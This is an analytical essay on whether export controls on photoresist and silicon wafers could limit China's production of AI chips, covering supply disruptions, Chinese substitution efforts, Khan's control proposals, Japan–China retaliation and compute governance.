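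Stocks and a partial flow of naphtha seem to have been enough. Chipmakers across Asia had been building inventories since late 2025. Japanese producers kept operating by using oil reserves and naphtha from outside the Middle East, according to Daiwa Institute of Research's *Uncertainties for the Japanese Economy Caused by the Naphtha Problem* (2026). Naphtha sales in Japan were 36 percent lower in April than a year earlier, and by May the price had risen 83 percent since the start of 2026.

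Under the run-out formula, stocks last much longer after a partial loss than after a complete one. If resist deliveries had fallen by the same 36 percent (r = 0.64), three months' stock would have lasted more than eight months. If deliveries had stopped completely on the first day of the war, it would have run out about two weeks before the war ended. The 36 percent figure is only an illustration, and the real fall was probably smaller, since resist makers can afford to outbid most other users of naphtha. The South China Morning Post estimated that stocks and partial substitution from the United States could support chip production for around six months, but the war was too short to test this estimate.

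### China's own wafers and resists

China has the strongest reason to replace Japanese materials. When Khan and colleagues wrote in 2021, Chinese firms had under 1 percent of the 300 mm wafer market but supplied about 12 percent of the 300 mm wafers that Chinese-owned fabs needed, though the second figure may include planned capacity. One Chinese company had introduced KrF resist for nodes of 150 nm and above, and others were developing ArF resist, but none of them made EUV resist.

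The more recent figures for resist come mainly from TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025), which collects reports from Asian news outlets:

| Resist | Reported result | Target or early step |
|---|---|---|
| All types | About 10% made in China in 2024 | 40% by 2026 |
| KrF | About 5% of Chinese demand | A new resist for 45 nm chips |
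| ArF | Almost all imported from Japan | Research to extend use beyond 28 nm |
| EUV | No Chinese product reported | A national testing standard, October 2025 |

The 40 percent figure is a goal, not a measure of what China makes now. If KrF and ArF are both as low as the table shows, most of the 10 percent presumably consists of older resists, which matter least for AI chips. The claim about 45 nm is surprising, because the same article associates KrF with chips of 110 to 180 nm. Even after a resist is developed, much work remains to qualify it at a fab and sell it in volume.

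China depends on imported resist, and a temporary pause in Shin-Etsu's deliveries in 2021 reportedly reduced efficiency at SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker, by about 20 percent. The figure is second-hand, from a Commercial Times report that TrendForce cites, and it is unclear what "efficiency" measures. The Hormuz closure apparently threatened fabs in China less than those elsewhere, mainly because Chinese fabs mostly make older chips that don't need EUV resist.

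China's progress in wafers is harder to judge. Chen (2026), in *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan*, reports that Chinese material makers are investing faster in advanced products. That doesn't show how much they produce, but China's share of 300 mm wafers has probably risen since the 2021 study.

In a CSET publication, Khan and colleagues call 300 mm wafers, together with the equipment for making them, "a significant chokepoint for China". Lin later described chokepoints in wafer production as "less strategic" on the blog of CSET's Supply Chain Explorer, giving only tools as examples: furnaces for growing crystals, machines for shaping them, wafer handlers, and bonders that join wafers together. Although the two publications appear to disagree about whether wafers are a chokepoint, Lin doesn't assess in the post how hard it would be to replace the wafers themselves.

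Lin argues that the furnaces and shaping machines are fairly cheap and simple, so other countries might learn to make them. This may be too hopeful for some tools. Defense One (2024) treated wafer-polishing equipment as a chokepoint because no Chinese company seemed able to make it, although Chinese research was showing promise. If Lin is right about the tools, the equipment half of the 2021 claim is weaker. But a Chinese producer with its own furnaces would still have to learn to make wafers smooth and pure enough for advanced chips, and then get them qualified.

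## Could materials be used to control AI compute?

China still imports almost all the resist it needs for advanced chips, so governments might be able to limit how many AI chips Chinese fabs make by stopping those imports. Under Khan's detailed plan, the allies would first slow China's construction of advanced fabs. If that failed, they would try to hold back its chip designers. Once China depended on imported chips, the allies could decide which Chinese buyers got them.

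In the first step, which Khan calls Option 2, the allies would restrict resists, photomasks and the machines that write photomasks, in addition to chipmaking tools. Khan argues that officials could easily tell which resists to restrict, because each lithography method serves a known range of nodes. He also argues that a resist ban would soon reduce output at fabs already running, because they need constant deliveries, while a ban on new scanners might not do so for years. Khan thinks even a temporary ban could do lasting damage, because China might be unwilling to pay to restart a fab that had closed.

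The evidence for this is thin. Khan cites Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea, which he says put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy. But Japan never blocked those exports, so the episode can't show how quickly a fab loses output without photoresist.

Option 2 does not include wafers. Khan lists them as uncontrolled in the appendix and says that Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea would have to act together to control them.

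Khan's proposal for controlling AI itself does not include materials. Sellers would report who buys server-grade AI chips and how many, and governments would refuse sales to anyone developing or using AI dangerously. They could do this by controlling chips as they leave the fab, chip designs, foreign chips made with American tools or software, and large purchases of cloud computing. Materials matter only indirectly, because if China had less photoresist, it would make fewer chips and import more, which would make the controls on imports more important.

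Governments could use a material to control AI compute only if five conditions hold. The material must be necessary for making AI chips. The supplying countries must act together. They must be able to restrict advanced chips without stopping production of most others. The target must be unable to replace the material in time, and the supplying countries must be able to withstand the target's retaliation.

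### Necessity

Making an advanced chip requires a wafer and resist, but a company can get AI computing power by importing chips or renting them through the cloud. Khan describes how a Chinese buyer could set up a shell company in the United States and rent computing power anonymously. Chips already in data centres need no more resist, and fabs would still finish those that were nearly complete when a ban began.

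Khan could reply that other controls cover imports and cloud services, while a materials control is meant to limit what China makes for itself. That is fair, but the control would then work only alongside the others. It would matter most if those were already strict and Chinese fabs had become China's main remaining source of AI chips.

Japan could affect far more AI chips by cutting off materials to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. But this would reduce the supply of chips for everyone, including the United States, and would be a poor way to choose who gets computing power.

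### Joint action and the current rules

If only some suppliers restrict a product, China can buy it from the rest. Khan gives the example of satellites, where foreign firms began serving the customers American firms had to turn away after the United States alone restricted exports. For photoresist, he thinks the smallest group of countries that could make controls work is Japan, the United States and South Korea. The corresponding group for wafers doesn't include the United States. Khan expects allies to cooperate more readily on chipmaking tools if the United States gives up some of its own sales too, but with wafers it would mostly be asking others to give up theirs.

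Countries already coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive goods to restrict. It works by consensus and includes Russia, so Khan proposes a smaller group of chip-producing countries. Taiwan, home to one of the five big wafer makers, is not a Wassenaar member.

Khan also proposes compensating suppliers with research funding equal to two years of lost gross margin. He estimates this would cost $11.2 billion for makers of fab equipment if the controls covered every fab in China. Compensating resist makers would cost much less. Even if China had bought all $720 million of the ArF immersion resist sold in 2019, two years of lost margin would come to about $650 million, using the 45 percent margin Khan assumes for equipment.

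The Wassenaar list covers resists made for wavelengths below 193 nm. That includes EUV resists but excludes ArF immersion resists, which are made for exactly 193 nm. Ordinary silicon wafers are not on the list either. Japan and the United States both write the list into their own rules, and Khan's table for January 2021 also shows controls on EUV resist but none on ArF immersion resist or 300 mm wafers.

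In October 2022, the United States went further and began requiring exporters to get a licence to send any item covered by US export law, even an unlisted one, to a Chinese fab that they know makes advanced chips. This rule covers American resist and wafers but generally not those from Japan.

Japan extended its own export control list in 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2023) explained that the additions would complement Wassenaar and took account of other countries' controls on chipmaking equipment. This is good evidence that Japan will join its allies in restricting tools, but it has taken no comparable public step on materials. Japanese firms can probably still sell ArF immersion resist and wafers to most Chinese fabs without a licence, unless separate rules on military use apply.

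Tokyo has the legal power to restrict exports of a product by listing it, after which exporters need the trade minister's permission to sell it abroad. The 2023 additions to the list took effect two months after publication, as did the ministry's 2025 revision. If ArF immersion resist were listed with the same notice, Chinese fabs would have time to stock up on fresh supplies before the control began.

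### The rumoured resist ban of 2025

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan. Rumours soon spread that Japan had stopped shipping photoresist to China. Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* treated the halt as real and predicted disruption at SMIC and at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker.

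The evidence for a government ban is weak. Some of the claims on Chinese social media named Canon and Nikon, which make lithography machines rather than resist. TrendForce relays a Commercial Times report that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused ArF resist shipments to certain Chinese fabs. But industry sources in the same report suggested the rumours arose because Shin-Etsu was short of capacity for KrF resist and had limited supplies to smaller Chinese customers.

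Tokyo had issued no official ban when TrendForce wrote in early December, and according to Asia Times neither the government nor the major suppliers had announced a halt. A long, complete halt is also unlikely because resist delivered before it began would have expired by about May 2026, and the resulting shutdowns at China's largest fabs would have been hard to hide. A brief or partial pause by one or two companies is still possible.

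### Aiming a control at AI chips

A ban on EUV resist would target advanced chips, since fabs use it only for the newest nodes. But it would add little unless China builds its own EUV scanners, because China can't buy them and a fab without one has no use for the resist. Khan notes that the Dutch government declined to renew an export licence for an EUV scanner in 2019, which he thought would hold Chinese fabs at 7 nm.

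Chinese fabs have to make their most advanced chips with ArF immersion, so a ban on the resists used in that process would affect those chips. However, fabs also use ArF immersion for ordinary chips at 28 nm and even 45 nm. A ban wide enough to stop Chinese AI chips would also stop many chips for cars and household electronics.

Wafers are even harder to aim, because AI chips use so few of them. The number of chips, or dies, that fit on a round wafer is roughly:

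N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a large AI die of 800 mm², this gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies.

If each AI accelerator contained two such dies and every die worked, ten million accelerators would need 20 million dies, or about 310,000 wafers. SEMI (2026) reports that producers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon wafers in 2025, equal in area to about 118 million 300 mm wafers. The accelerators would use about 0.26 percent of that area.

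Memory adds more than the processors do. If each accelerator came with 96 memory dies of 110 mm², the memory would need about 1.7 million wafers, bringing the total to 2 million. If half of all the dies then failed, the total would double to nearly 4 million, which is still only 3.3 percent of the world's supply. (The share of 300 mm wafers alone would be somewhat higher, since SEMI's total includes smaller sizes.)

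A fab that was short of wafers would have strong reasons to use them for AI chips first. SEMI puts total wafer revenue at $11.4 billion, so the silicon area of one 300 mm wafer sold for about $96 on average. Advanced wafers cost more, but each holds enough dies for 32 accelerators. If each accelerator sold for $25,000, the wafer would end up in products worth $800,000. Few other chips would bring in as much per wafer. In China, the state could also order fabs to prioritize AI chips. A partial cut in wafer supplies would therefore mostly reduce the output of cheaper chips.

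The same applies to a partial cut in ArF immersion resist, though less strongly. Without EUV, a fab has to expose some layers several times to make the finest patterns, and each exposure can need a fresh coat of resist. Advanced Chinese chips therefore use more resist per wafer than 28 nm chips.

Governments could instead refuse licences for sales to advanced fabs and grant them for sales to other fabs. For chipmaking tools, Khan suggests blocking sales to any firm that owns an advanced fab until it sells the fab, or inspecting where the tools go. He considers the risk of diversion low because the tools are room-sized and fragile, and usually need the maker's help to install.

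Wafers and bottles of resist are much easier to move. They could pass through a third country, and Japan has little legal power over its goods once they leave. A fab may struggle to use resist tailored to another fab's process, but this is less of an obstacle with wafers. SEMI reports that advanced chips require higher-quality wafers, so a control could cover only the best grades. However, older 300 mm lines that could still buy lower grades might be able to buy the best ones too.

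### Replacement in time

Resist does better on this test than on the previous one. It has a short shelf life and new suppliers take a long time to qualify, so a complete and well-enforced ban would probably hurt Chinese fabs before domestic producers could fill the gap.

Wafers are a weaker candidate. Khan argues that allies should control an item only if China cannot make it. He cites China's national supercomputing centres, which turned to Chinese-designed processors after the United States stopped them from buying Intel's. China already makes 300 mm wafers, so his rule, read strictly, would exclude them, although it might still allow controls on only the highest grades.

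A ban would also help China's resist makers by giving them customers who couldn't buy resist elsewhere. To address this, Khan says allies should restrict the equipment for making a material along with the material itself. But the equipment in Option 2 makes photomasks, not resist. An equivalent restriction for resist would presumably have to cover its ingredients, such as the raw material Mitsubishi Chemical sells to resist makers.

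China has also changed its priorities since Khan wrote. It gave 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies to fabs and only 8 percent to equipment and materials together. TrendForce now reports that the government is steering the second phase of its national chip fund towards resist and other key materials, and pressing Chinese fabs to buy from qualified local suppliers.

### Chinese retaliation

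Khan thought China might restrict raw materials such as rare earths and gallium, but that drastic action was unlikely because it would drive supply chains out of the country. After China briefly curbed rare earth exports in 2010, its share of primary production fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018.

China has since acted more forcefully than this suggests, though in response to Takaichi's remarks, not to any control on resist. In January 2026 it announced what DW describes as a ban on exporting dual-use goods (civilian goods that also have military uses) to Japan. It then named particular targets, according to CISTEC's *中国当局が日本企業等を「輸出規制管理リスト」(計 20 団体)及び「注視リスト」(計 20 団体)に追加掲載（速報）* (2026), a bulletin from a Japanese export-control information centre. In February, and again in June, China barred dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list. It also prohibits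 foreign companies from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the barred organisations.

China's controls on tungsten show how such measures can affect chip production. Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride gas to make the tiny connections inside advanced chips. Ma (2026) reports in *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* that Japan's tungsten imports from China in April were half the 2025 monthly average, and that the price of the gas had tripled in a year. Two Japanese producers planned to stop making the gas in July and had warned customers including Samsung. A dispute between China and Japan could therefore reduce chip output in South Korea, and a resist control would need South Korea's help.

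Another measure affects Shin-Etsu directly. Since 8 September 2026, companies importing dichlorosilane from Japan have had to leave cash deposits of up to 99.2 percent with Chinese customs. Fabs use this gas to form thin films of silicon and other materials, and Japan is the leading producer of the purest grades. Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026) names Shin-Etsu among the exporters affected and reports that Tokyo protested. The Chinese commerce ministry alleges that Japanese firms sold the gas at unfairly low prices, by margins of 80.8 to 99.2 percent, according to Global Times' *China finds dumping of Japan-origin dichlorosilane imports in preliminary probe* (2026). The deposits are provisional, pending a final ruling.

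China's anti-dumping deposits on Japanese DCS are the opposite of a Japanese embargo, because China is making the material more expensive for its own fabs. Beijing must think that those fabs can find other sources or absorb the cost. Li (2026) suggests in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS* that the measure could speed up the fabs' move to domestic suppliers. China would risk much more by imposing similar deposits on ArF immersion resist.

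Rare earths are a bigger threat to Japan. Takahide Kiuchi, an economist at Nomura Research Institute, estimated that a one-year Chinese ban on rare earth exports would cost the Japanese economy about ¥2.6 trillion ($16.6 billion), the Inquirer reported. That is about equal to Shin-Etsu's annual revenue and more than 20 times the 2019 world market for ArF immersion resist. Economic losses and sales aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests why Tokyo might hesitate to restrict exports of chip materials.

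Shin-Etsu is itself exposed to such a ban because it makes rare earth magnets. It plans to build a rare earth refinery in Fukui, where it already has two refining sites. TechNews, citing Nikkei, puts the investment at ¥35 billion or more, with the Japanese government paying ¥17.5 billion. The plant is meant to reduce Japan's reliance on China, according to Wang (2026), *Shin-Etsu plans rare earth plant in Japan to counter China supply curbs*. Once running, the plant would make Chinese retaliation easier to bear, but only if it can get ore or scrap from outside China.

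China still has ways to retaliate if Japan restricts resist, though Japan arguably has less to lose now that China has already retaliated over something else. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, judged in December 2025 that China held "more cards" than Japan and could still restrict travel or car imports, according to The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2026). Japan would also bear most of the retaliation for a policy whose benefits its allies would share. Khan's research funding would cover suppliers' lost sales, but not the wider economy's losses from retaliation.

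### Materials compared with tools, fabs and chips

Khan ranks materials below lithography tools. He calls EUV and ArF immersion scanners China's most important chokepoints, and only the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries that make them, would need to cooperate to control them. He ranks materials above the software and designs that Chinese chip designers use, which he would restrict only if controls on tools and materials failed. He thinks the simplest and most powerful way to control AI chips in particular is the American rule that can cover foreign chips made with American tools or software.

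Later writing on AI governance has mostly focused on the same few steps. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate AI through computing power because it is detectable (large data centres are hard to hide), excludable (governments can deny people chips) and quantifiable (officials can count both the chips and the calculations they perform), and because its supply chain is concentrated. As examples of this concentration, they cited Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV scanners.

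Materials meet only some of these criteria. Governments can deny resist to a buyer, and few countries supply it. But a delivery of resist or wafers tells officials little about how much computing power will result, because the same wafer can become AI processors or simple chips. They would need to know what the fab did with it. A finished AI chip, by contrast, has a known performance, and officials can ask who bought it.

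Akimitsu's company-level concentration scores also favour other targets, such as EUV machines. But they don't measure whether a control can affect equipment that China already owns. Restricting resist could affect that equipment, unlike a ban on new scanners.
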